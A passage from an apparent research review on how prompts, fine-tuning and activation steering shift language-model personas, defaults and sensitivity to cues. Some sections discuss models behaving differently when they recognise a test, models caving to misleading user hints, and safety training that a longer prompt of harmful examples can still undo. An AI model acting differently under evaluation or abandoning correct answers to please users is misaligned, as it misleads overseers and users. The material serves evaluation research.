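Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the average is (3, 1) for answers about the sea and (1, 1) for other answers. Then v is (2, 0), the two groups score 3 and 1, and a new answer with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, three quarters of the way towards the sea group. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups. Lu and colleagues used this kind of comparison to place the default assistant among 275 roles. Researchers have also extracted similar directions, known as persona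 vectors, for individual character traits.

A projection doesn't require the behaviour to appear in the text, so it can detect a tendency in a model whose unprompted rate is 0%. But the quality of a direction depends on the answers used to compute it. If the sea answers were also longer and more cheerful, v will partly measure length and cheerfulness. The scores have no natural units, and a direction taken from the original model may fit the fine-tuned one less well. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Researchers test this by adding v to the activations while the model runs (activation steering) and checking whether the behaviour becomes more frequent.

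### The propensity model

The model of propensities by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues combines answers to many questions into one estimate of the underlying tendency, θ. Each question has an ideal band for θ, from l to u. For example, one question offers a choice between a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 and a 75.2% chance of $515. Its ideal band for risk aversion runs from −1 to +3, so a mild taste for risk does no harm, but a strong one leads to the gamble.

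The product of the two logistic curves makes a hill over this band. In a narrow band the hill would be too low, so the full formula adjusts the slope a and the height:

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)², where r = (u − l)/2 and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

For the question about $500, with a = 1, the formula gives a probability of 100% at the middle of the band, 54% at θ = −1 and 17% at θ = −2.

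GPT-4.1 set the bands, using written descriptions of seven levels from −3 to +3. For each question it decided how far θ could move in either direction before a model would choose the unbiased option less than half the time. The estimate of θ is then the value that makes the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable, which is the value that maximises

Σ [yᵢ log Pᵢ(θ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − Pᵢ(θ))]

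where yᵢ is 1 if the model chose correctly on question i and 0 otherwise.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 350 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Twelve models answered the questions under seven system prompts, which ranged from an absolute bias in one direction to an absolute bias in the other. The models also answered with no system prompt, which gave an estimate of their default behaviour.

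| Model, no system prompt | Red over blue | Risk aversion | Extraversion | Ultracrepidarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 1.28 | −2.79 | 0.59 | −0.57 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 1.11 | −0.20 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | −0.02 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | −0.76 | −1.34 | −0.22 | −0.55 |

Some of these defaults are uncertain. Llama 3.2 appears strongly drawn to risk with no prompt, but a prompt telling it to have no systematic preference moved the estimate to +1.33, on the cautious side. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 both have a risk estimate of exactly −1.34, whether given no prompt or the neutral prompt. In all four cases the fitted curve explained none of the variation in the answers, so the shared value may reflect the set of questions more than the models. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also describe o1 as leaning introverted, based on an estimate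 of −0.94, but the standard error of 1.96 is too large to tell whether it leans introverted or extraverted.

To test the approach on other tasks, the researchers trained programs to predict which questions a model would get right. One version used ratings of how heavily each question draws on 18 abilities, and others added the propensity bands. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a program ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. On 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable, adding all four propensities raised the average AUROC from 0.673 to 0.693 for models with a neutral prompt. On six existing tests, including law-school and civil-service exams, adding the bands for three propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 when the program predicted results on a test it had not trained on, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. The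 bands added almost nothing when the program had trained on questions from the same tests.

These gains are small but fairly consistent. They support the bands more directly than they support the estimates of θ, because the programs took the demands of each question as input, but not θ.

### The case that measured profiles are artefacts

Many claims about the character of language models come from questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) argue in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that most of the differences between models on these questionnaires come from how each model tends to use the answer scale.

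Suppose that a model answers 4, on a scale from 1 to 5, to every statement it receives. It agrees with "I worry about things", which suggests that it is anxious. It also agrees with "I keep my cool", which suggests the reverse. A questionnaire made up only of statements like the first would give it a high score for neuroticism, and one made up only of statements like the second would give it a low score. Meyer and colleagues express this as

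answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait, b the response bias, and k is +1 for a forward statement and −1 for a reversed one. If F and R are a model's average answers to forward and reversed statements, the trait is m + (F − R)/2 and the bias is (F + R)/2 − m. For the model that always answers 4, the trait is exactly at the midpoint and the bias is +1. The case is not far-fetched: five of the models they tested gave the same number in answer to all 300 statements of a personality inventory.

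One study tested 56 chat models: 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones. They took a personality inventory covering five traits and a further 24 scales and tasks measuring attitudes to risk, all of which large groups of people had already taken. If a trait drives the answers, respondents who score high on forward statements should score low on reversed ones. Across the five traits, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models. The study calculates the share of variation due to bias as (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

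Across all 29 scales and tasks, models appeared less consistent as the share of reversed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95. They seemed more consistent than people on scales with few or no reversed items, but their consistency fell to about zero on scales with a balance of forward and reversed items. The pattern held across ten ways of presenting the questions, and for both self-descriptions and choices between gambles. Among open-weight models, bias declined only slightly with size. Proprietary models were less biased, but the profiles of even leading ones, such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, shifted substantially between forward and reversed items.

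A shared trained character probably doesn't explain why the questionnaire found little variation in traits among the models. If the models shared a strong character, their estimates would be well to one side of each trait's midpoint, but they clustered near it.

Even so, each model's biases were stable, especially within one questionnaire, so models do have lasting habits, if only in how they use a rating scale. Meyer and colleagues accept that post-training can instil tendencies such as helpfulness and sycophancy, and they warn against concluding that models have no dispositions at all. They took one answer per item with random sampling switched off, and did not examine ordinary written answers. Counting answers that mention the sea involves no rating scale, so this bias can't inflate the count. Multiple-choice tests, including those of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, are more exposed to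 it unless the options that show a tendency appear equally often in each position.

### Personas and models in EigenBench

*EigenBench* has models answer everyday questions, mostly from the forum r/AskReddit, and has other models judge which of two answers better fits a written set of values, rather than using rating scales. Surveys asking the same models to rate themselves gave quite different results. Grok 4 rated its own kindness 7 out of 7 but came sixth of eight in the judged comparison, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating and came third.

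In the test of five models under five personas, the 79% attributed to personas and the 21% attributed to models come from splitting the variance of 25 scores:

total variance = average variance within each model + variance of the models' averages

The first term, 79%, covers everything that changes when one model switches persona, including cases in which a persona affects one model more than another. The second term is the remaining 21%. The effect personas have regardless of the model is therefore at most 79%.

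Meyer and colleagues studied how models differ on questionnaires in their default state, whereas *EigenBench* compares written answers across assigned personas. The two results are compatible, because a model can have a recognisable manner that persists across personas even if a personality inventory fails to measure it. Both results give reason to doubt that a score from a single prompt describes a model in general.

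A high score doesn't show whether a behaviour comes from the prompt or from fine-tuning. *EigenBench* measured how loving Llama 3.1 8B's answers were. The plain model scored 1426, compared with 1579 when its prompt included a description of loving values and 1573 after fine-tuning on the same values.

### Errors by judge models

Researchers who need to classify thousands of answers usually give the job to another model. Such a judge has a sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, and a specificity, the share of other answers it correctly passes over. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation between the true rate and the rate that the judge reports:

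reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, a behaviour that never occurs gets a reported rate of 3%, and one with a true rate of 1% gets 3.9%. False alarms thus set a floor that can hide a rare behaviour. Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends along with a suitable confidence interval:

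true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction needs a sample of answers that people have checked, and this sample must be large if the behaviour is rare. If the judge makes no false alarms on 100 checked answers, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3% under the rule of three. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If the correction's denominator is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes ten points in the corrected rate. Comparing a trained model with a control removes the floor set by false alarms, provided the judge is equally accurate on both, but it still underestimates the difference between them.

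Missed cases can matter as much as false alarms. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated customer transactions, the judge caught only about 20% of defects. If it raised no false alarms, a reported defect rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 50%. The paper presents this calculation as an illustration, not an estimate, and concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

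Judges that compare two answers may also favour one because of the order in which they appear. In tests for *EigenBench*, GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever answer came first in 42% of pairs, and Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever came second in 40%. Asking them to comment on each answer separately before choosing reduced these figures to 24% and 26%. *EigenBench* also presents every pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts conflict.

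A model used as a judge may favour its own answers. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) profiled 18 models with 21 prompts and used Claude Opus 4.1 as the only judge. Claude Opus 4.1 was also one of the models tested, and it received a perfect score for resisting sycophancy. A Llama model did too, so the score may be fair, but the study had no second judge to check it.

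### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Suppose a model mentions the sea in 35% of its answers to ordinary prompts but in only 1% of its answers to prompts that resemble a test. If 80% of a tester's prompts resemble a test, the measured rate will be 7.8%. Collecting more answers will narrow the confidence interval around 7.8% but will not correct the error.

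*EigenBench* hides from the models that they will be judged, and on which values. They therefore cannot simply match their answers to the criteria, but they may still recognise the style of a question. Standard questionnaires are especially easy to recognise because their items and typical answers appear all over the web. Meyer and colleagues found that models' profiles were more stable on personality scales than on risk scales, with an average bias of 0.30 against 0.51, and suggest that familiarity from training data may explain this. If so, a stable personality profile may partly reflect how people answer the inventory.

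A tester can check for the problem by comparing how often the behaviour appears in answers to questions from real conversations and to questions written for the test. If the rates differ, the real questions give the better estimate of the default, although a difference in subject matter could also explain the gap.

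## What a cue in the prompt does and how long it lasts

A cue affects the output only through what the network computes while the cue is in the text. Suppose a program places the old-sailor line in front of a user's question about soup. The network's attention component lets the activations at each word incorporate information from those at earlier words. The activations at the end of the question therefore carry information from the sailor line, which makes an opening such as "Ahoy" more probable. Once the answer contains "Ahoy", that word also makes further sailor talk more likely.

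*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures this build-up in Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. The model was prompted to be a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant, and then answered a question about looking at the stars. The researchers ran each answer through the same model under a mismatched prompt and recorded the surprise, a standard measure of how improbable a text is. The surprise began high and fell towards its level under the matching prompt as the answer went on. In an interpretation the paper calls speculative, each word of the answer shifts probability from the default Assistant to the role.

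### Prior odds and evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, express such a shift as an equation. They assume that pretraining gives a model a set of latent concepts, such as different personalities, and that the context changes how probable each one is. In the simplest case there are two: a target concept c, here the sailor, and its complement c′, which covers everything else. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the odds after a context x are

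p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, meaning the odds before any examples. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the examples are under c than under c′. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 99 and each example is ten times as probable from a sailor as from anyone else. The odds become 10 to 99 after one example, 100 to 99 after two and 1,000 to 99 after three, so the probability that the examples come from a sailor rises from 1% to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. Each example adds 2.3 to the log-odds, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, steeply around 50% and then levels off.

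In practice, later examples add less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the contribution of the nth example shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), a pattern that earlier studies of long prompts had found. Adding up N such contributions gives a total that grows as N^(1−α), and the full equation is

log-odds of c = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the log of the prior odds and γ sets how much evidence the examples provide. The last term is the effect of activation steering, where m is the steering strength and a is the effect per unit of strength. Because steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change in the prior. One could regard fine-tuning as a lasting change in b, though they did not fine-tune any models. The table uses invented values of b = −4.6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with steering that adds 2.3.

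| Examples in the prompt | Probability of c, no steering | Probability of c, with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% |
| 4 | 7% | 43% |
| 16 | 35% | 85% |
| 36 | 80% | 98% |
| 64 | 97% | 99.7% |

Steering shifts the whole curve to the left. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which c becomes as probable as c′:

N* = [−(b + am)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This is 21 examples without steering and about five with it. The formula also affects how testers should interpret the number of counterexamples needed to overturn a default. If every counterexample had the same effect (α = 0), a default at log-odds of 6.9 would take 1.5 times as many as a default at 4.6. With α = 0.5, it would take more than twice as many (48 compared with 21).

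To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions that ask whether a given statement is something the model would say. Three sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. "Yes" fits the persona for only half the statements, so a model can't match a persona by agreeing with everything. The researchers put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt, applied 33 steering strengths and measured the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. They fitted the equation to the results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at the others.

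For Llama-3.1-8B, the equation's predictions correlated with the held-out results at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and its predicted values of N* correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The overall correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, although that model began to match a persona after only a few examples. For traits that the models already leaned towards, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

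The fits are close, but the held-out data came from new steering strengths, not new personas. The equation also describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers. The results are therefore better evidence that the curve is S-shaped and that the two effects add than that the network carries out Bayesian inference. The effects did not always add, because very strong steering pushed answers towards 50% whatever the prompt contained. Steering also had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini. Concepts do not always come in isolated pairs either. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also changed how strongly it represented anger.

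The value of b in these experiments comes from yes-or-no questions about what the model would say, so it doesn't measure how often the model says those things unprompted in everyday conversation. The equation still helps explain why some cues need far more support than others. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a system prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B adopt the identity of each of 15 historical figures every time. When the researchers instead put 32 facts associated with a figure in the context, the model adopted the identity in 50.4% of cases on average. The rate was 80–100% for more famous figures and 0% for obscure ones. A very low prior for the obscure figures would produce that pattern, since 32 facts might then be too few to reach the steep part of the curve.

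### How long a cue lasts within one text

The belief-dynamics equation includes the number of examples but not where they come in a text or how much text follows them. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied both with a one-word cue. Olmo-3-7B, a base model, solved 42% of the problems in the MATH-500 mathematics test. When the researchers started its answers with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", it solved 78%. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the data from mid-training, a stage that follows the main part of pretraining, and the word had become associated with working through a problem and checking the result.

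Wang and colleagues then inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs of an answer. In paragraph 1 or 2, it raised accuracy from 38% with no cue to 69–71%, but in paragraphs 3 to 6 it lowered accuracy to 23–30%.

They also compared the network's activations after the cue with activations from a collection of training documents. For each point in the answer, they found the ten most similar points in the collection and calculated the share that came from reasoning examples. The table shows how many percentage points higher this share was with the cue than without it, for the same answer.

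| Position of "Okay" | At the cue | 16 tokens later | 64 later | 128 later | 256 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 2 | +86 | +36 | +29 | +30 | +21 |
| Paragraph 3 | +65 | +12 | +2 | +6 | +7 |
| Paragraph 4 | +44 | +4 | +3 | +5 | +2 |
| Paragraph 6 | +37 | +4 | −3 | +3 | −3 |

In paragraphs 1 and 2, the shift lasted through the next 128 tokens, but in paragraphs 3 to 6 it was brief. A cue at the very start had the longest-lasting effect. About a thousand tokens later, 71% of the nearest neighbours still came from reasoning examples, compared with 64% in answers without the cue.

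Much of this persistence probably comes from the text that the cue leads the model to write. Phrases such as "let me double-check" appeared in 97% of answers that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To", and each such phrase is a further cue to keep reasoning. An "Okay" in paragraph 4 follows three paragraphs in another style, which are evidence against the style that "Okay" suggests. The effect also depends on the kind of text. On web pages, similarity to reasoning examples fell from 79% to 5% within eight tokens of a paragraph-opening "Okay". The figures in the table come from one model and 100 mathematics problems per position, so they do not show how long cues last in general.

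### Drift over a conversation

An assigned persona can fade in the same way over many turns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of chat with itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews similar results and describes a suspected cause, which is that the system prompt loses influence relative to the rest of the context as the conversation grows. Models that forget their instructions this way eventually return to their default response patterns.

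A model's default manner can also drift during a long session. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found that some moved substantially away from their usual assistant persona. The change began almost immediately in some models and after tens of steps in others, while one model hardly changed over as many as 1,500 steps. Compacting the conversation to save space did not reliably restore the persona, but repeating an instruction brought it back. The accumulated text acts as a cue, so a default rate measured on single questions may be a poor guide to behaviour hundreds of steps into a session.

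A persona can also outlast the instruction that created it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examined agents that lose the persona from their system prompt but still have the earlier conversation in which they used it. Some agent programs have accidentally caused this when resuming a session. Whether the persona continued depended on the rest of the interaction. Deleting a persona instruction is sure to end its effect only if the program also deletes the replies written in that persona.

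### Sensitivity to cues

Suppose two models each mention the sea in 1% of ordinary answers. The sailor line raises the rate to 60% in one and to 5% in the other. They have the same default but differ in their sensitivity to the cue, which can be written as

sensitivity = log-odds with the cue − log-odds without it

The first model's sensitivity is 5.0 and the second's is 1.7. In the belief-dynamics equation, training that changes b changes the default, and training that changes γ changes the sensitivity to examples. Training can change one without changing the other proportionally.

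Wang and colleagues showed this by editing training data. They trained Olmo-3-7B from the same checkpoint on the original version of a ten-billion-token dataset and on two edited versions. In the first edited version, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. In the second, they also changed many "Question:" labels to "Okay,", so that "okay" now introduced short questions. The table gives the share of MATH-500 problems solved.

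| Start of the answer | Original data | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Okay" also used for questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

After the first edit, the probability that the model would start a paragraph with "Okay" by itself fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. Yet when the researchers supplied the word, the model still went on to reason, presumably because it had learned the association before this stage of training. Giving "Okay" a new use did remove its effect, even though accuracy without a cue was at its highest.

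Reinforcement learning instead raised the probability that Olmo would open with the full stop, blank line and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. Given that opening, the trained and base models continued in much the same way. Much of the apparent new default of careful reasoning was therefore an existing response to a cue that the model now produced itself. Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, so the result may not carry over to longer training pipelines. They also found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

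Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied misleading cues in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. When a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, a model may give up a correct answer and choose B, which the paper calls caving. In the chat template, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong answer suggested by the cue at a rate of 0.22. Placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised this to 0.69 without any training. After fine-tuning on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading cue, the rate was between 0.86 and 0.94, compared with 0.80 for a version trained on 939,000 examples.

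The base model could barely answer questions in the chat template. On a broader set of questions, it got 3% right without a hint and 25% with the eight turns in place, so caving rose partly because the model became better able to use the format. In plain text, which base models handle better, most base models already followed hints, and assistant training significantly reduced caving in four of six models. Gupta and colleagues traced much of the behaviour to a few attention heads, the units that make up the attention component. Resetting eight heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69–92% of the changed answers in three models. Similar heads were present before assistant training, and the training seems to have made them active in conversations.

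The clearest example of sensitivity to a cue changing separately from default behaviour comes from the final reinforcement-learning stage. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after this stage in 13 tests. The hint's effect on the probability of the wrong answer grew by 1 to 12 percentage points in 12 of them, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant. The models' confidence in the correct answer without a hint did not reliably change, so testing only without hints would have missed the difference.

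Developers can also try to make a model less sensitive to cues through consistency training, which teaches it to respond the same way with and without a cue. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four versions of this training to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, matching the models' output words, activations, attention patterns or rates of giving each answer. When the hint used as a cue came first, as in training, every version cut the caving that the hint caused by at least 80%. Accuracy on questions without hints fell by no more than five percentage points.

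On questions that a model got wrong without a hint, training reduced its use of correct hints about as much as its use of wrong ones, with a difference of −2 to +7 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because a model can satisfy the training objective by ignoring all hints. Gupta and colleagues tried two training targets that took account of whether the hint was right, but these mostly weakened the training's effect on wrong hints as well. The training's effect also depended on where the hint appeared. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, the versions that matched activations and attention removed less than a tenth of the caving.

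A change in a model's default answer can look like a change in its sensitivity to hints. After the version of fine-tuning that matched answer rates, Gemma chose option D on 54% of questions without a hint. A model that favours D will often fail to follow a hint towards A, B or C, even if it has not become better at resisting hints. When Gupta and colleagues gave the original model a similar preference for D, much of the fine-tuned version's advantage on new types of cue disappeared.

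### Internal representations

A prompt and fine-tuning can produce equally accurate answers through different internal processes. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference, tested this with an artificial task. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, representing a point on a square. A straight line divided the square, and the model had to label points on one side "Baz" and points on the other "Rud". Llama3-8B received the same examples in the same order, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data.

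With 200 examples of each label, the two methods reached similar accuracy on new points. The researchers then compared the activations for all 10,000 possible inputs. In the early layers, the activations looked alike under both methods. By the middle layers, fine-tuning had collapsed them into two groups pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. This removed much of the information that distinguished one "Baz" point from another. With examples in the prompt, the activations remained varied and specific to each input through all the layers. The fine-tuned model was also more confident in its answers.

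The prompted model relied more on habits that probably came from pretraining. It tended to draw the dividing line near the diagonal, as though the task were to pick the larger number. When the examples in the prompt strictly alternated between the two labels, it continued the alternation, so it gave every new point the same label, whatever the numbers were. The pull towards the diagonal was weaker with fine-tuning.

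Confavreux and colleagues suggest that the collapse may explain why fine-tuning on few examples sometimes generalises poorly, but they showed only that the two occur together. They found the same collapse in Qwen3-8B. The collapse increased with further training even after accuracy stopped improving, so testing accuracy alone would not reveal it. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters made the collapse milder, but the activations still resembled those from full fine-tuning much more than those from a prompt.

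## Whether prompts and fine-tuning move the same quantity

Prompting a model to speak as a sailor and fine-tuning it to do so both make it more likely to mention the sea. Several research groups have proposed that both act on the same quantity, the log-odds that the speaker in the text is a sailor. If so, a tester who knew how much each adds to the log-odds could predict the effect of using both, or work out how many counterexamples would cancel a round of training. If fine-tuning works in some other way, for example by tying certain replies to a certain format, these calculations will be wrong.

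### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. When a language model continues a text, it gives different probabilities to the personas that could be speaking.
2. A prompt supplies evidence about which persona is speaking, and so changes those probabilities while it is in the context.
3. Fine-tuning changes the prior, meaning the probabilities that apply before any prompt arrives.
4. The two changes add up in log-odds.

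Researchers often call these probabilities the model's beliefs. The word refers to numbers that account for the model's output and implies nothing about consciousness.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, state the conclusion as an equation:

log-odds of a persona = prior + change from fine-tuning + change from context

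The prior here covers pretraining and any post-training before the experiment. The last term comes from the belief-dynamics equation of Bigelow and colleagues, who varied the prompt but did not change the weights.

Reasonable evidence supports the claim that models spread probability over personas and revise it as a prompt grows. Bigelow and colleagues found the expected S-shaped curves in models' answers, and *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a matching pattern in activations. In the second study, researchers gave a chat model statements typical of one of three personas (psychopathic, agreeable or interested in science) and described its internal state as a mixture of the three. By the end of the prompt, the correct persona's share averaged 0.96. The researchers chose the three personas that were easiest to tell apart, so the results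 might be less clear for others. The claims about fine-tuning are harder to establish.

### A worked example

Suppose a model mentions the sea in 1% of its ordinary answers, which is −4.6 in log-odds. The table shows what the equation predicts if a sailor prompt adds 5, a short round of training adds 4, a long round adds 10, and a set of sea-free examples in the prompt subtracts 5.

| Situation | Log-odds | Rate |
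|---|---|---|
| Original model | −4.6 | 1% |
| Original model with the sailor prompt | 0.4 | 60% |
| Short training | −0.6 | 36% |
| Short training with the sailor prompt | 4.4 | 99% |
| Short training with counter-evidence | −5.6 | 0.4% |
| Long training | 5.4 | 99.5% |
| Long training with counter-evidence | 0.4 | 60% |

The same counter-evidence almost eliminates the behaviour after short training but only reduces its rate to 60% after long training. Once the rate is near 100%, more training hardly changes it but still makes the behaviour harder to cancel. The sailor prompt adds 5 to the log-odds both in the original model and after long training, but this raises the rate by 59 percentage points in the first case and by less than half a point in the second.

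To check whether the effects of the prompt and the training add, a researcher needs four rates: with neither, with each alone, and with both. If they do, the prompt should add the same amount to the log-odds before and after training. The rates that Zhao and colleagues measured for harmful requests can't be used to test this, because four of the six are 0% or 100%, which have no finite log-odds.

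Additivity also implies that training doesn't change how sensitive a model is to cues. The experiments by Wang and colleagues with "Okay" and by Gupta and colleagues with misleading hints show that training sometimes does change this sensitivity, so the equation can hold only for some kinds of training.

### Early evidence for a change of prior

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, looked for a way to tell a change in the prior from a change in what a model knows. They assumed that a model given n examples of a task works out which task they come from by Bayes' rule. With one alternative task, the probability it gives to the next example is

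(P₊^(Kn+1) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) ρ₋) / (P₊^(Kn) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) ρ₋)

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the correct task and the alternative, P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of an example under each task, and K sets how much each example counts. Fitting the formula before and after fine-tuning shows which of these numbers changed.

The difference matters for safety training. Suppose each example of harmful behaviour is three times as probable from a harmful persona as from the assistant. If the harmful persona has a prior of 1%, five examples in the prompt are enough to make it the more likely speaker. If safety training cuts the prior a hundredfold, to 0.01%, nine examples are enough. The training has made the behaviour much rarer in ordinary use, but a slightly longer prompt can still bring it back.

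Arora and colleagues trained very small models on artificial text produced by five random processes, then fine-tuned them on text from one of the five. A little fine-tuning sharply changed the models' prior over the processes but left their knowledge of each process largely intact. More fine-tuning also damaged their knowledge of the other four. Direct preference optimisation changed more than the prior, and even lowered the probabilities of text from the process it was supposed to favour.

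The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour than the base version, but enough examples in the prompt still produced it. Arora and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning had changed the prior but not the underlying knowledge. They were cautious about the Bayesian interpretation. In seven chat models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, an S-shaped curve with no Bayesian assumptions fitted slightly better than their formula, with an average error of 0.160 against 0.163. The formula was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but only in the artificial models.

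### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic apply the same reasoning to the character of AI assistants in their persona selection model. Pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, an input x with an output y, then acts as evidence, raising the probability of hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer x with y and lowering that of the others. Training still leaves a distribution, so a prompt can narrow it further.

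To predict how training on an example will affect a model, Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Someone who uses archaic names for birds probably lives in the nineteenth century, and a model trained on such names has given the number of US states as 38. Insecure code suggests a malicious programmer if nobody asked for it but an obedient one if somebody did, so how much an example adds to the log-odds of a persona depends on the prompt it was paired with in training.

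The best evidence that prompts and training share a mechanism comes from persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt could each move a model along the same directions, for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Adding the directions to the activations also produced the traits. Marks and colleagues conclude that changes made in training can be regarded as conditioning, which is also what a prompt does. They caution that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may find them more often.

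Marks and colleagues also describe a stricter view, that fine-tuning only updates the model's hypotheses about who is speaking, but they consider it somewhat too strong. Post-trained models contain some features that the base models lack, though in one study these made up less than 1%. Models also learn skills that no persona from pretraining had, such as the syntax for calling Anthropic's tools.

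One of their own experiments also counts against the strict view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text, written from the user's side, in which a coin toss would decide the next task. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the text, the base model usually gave both outcomes about the same probability. An ordinary user's coin should not favour what the Assistant prefers, so post-training had changed more than the model's predictions of what the Assistant would say. The Assistant's traits may have spread to the other text the model writes.

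### New associations and patches

On the rival view, fine-tuning also builds new associations, or patches that apply only in certain contexts. Marks and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a patch. A model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Learning to switch would leave the odds of Alice and Bob unchanged in all other conversations, so no single prior over the two would describe the result.

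Berczi and colleagues allow for both a patch and a persona, and offer a reason why training often produces a persona. If three odd habits are unrelated and each has a prior probability of 1%, the chance of all three together is one in a million. A persona that would have all three habits, with a prior of one in 10,000, is a hundred times as probable, so training on the three together should favour the persona. Training on a single habit may favour a patch. This account predicts that training on varied data about one character will affect behaviour more broadly than training on repetitive data, but it doesn't give the exact boundary between the two outcomes.

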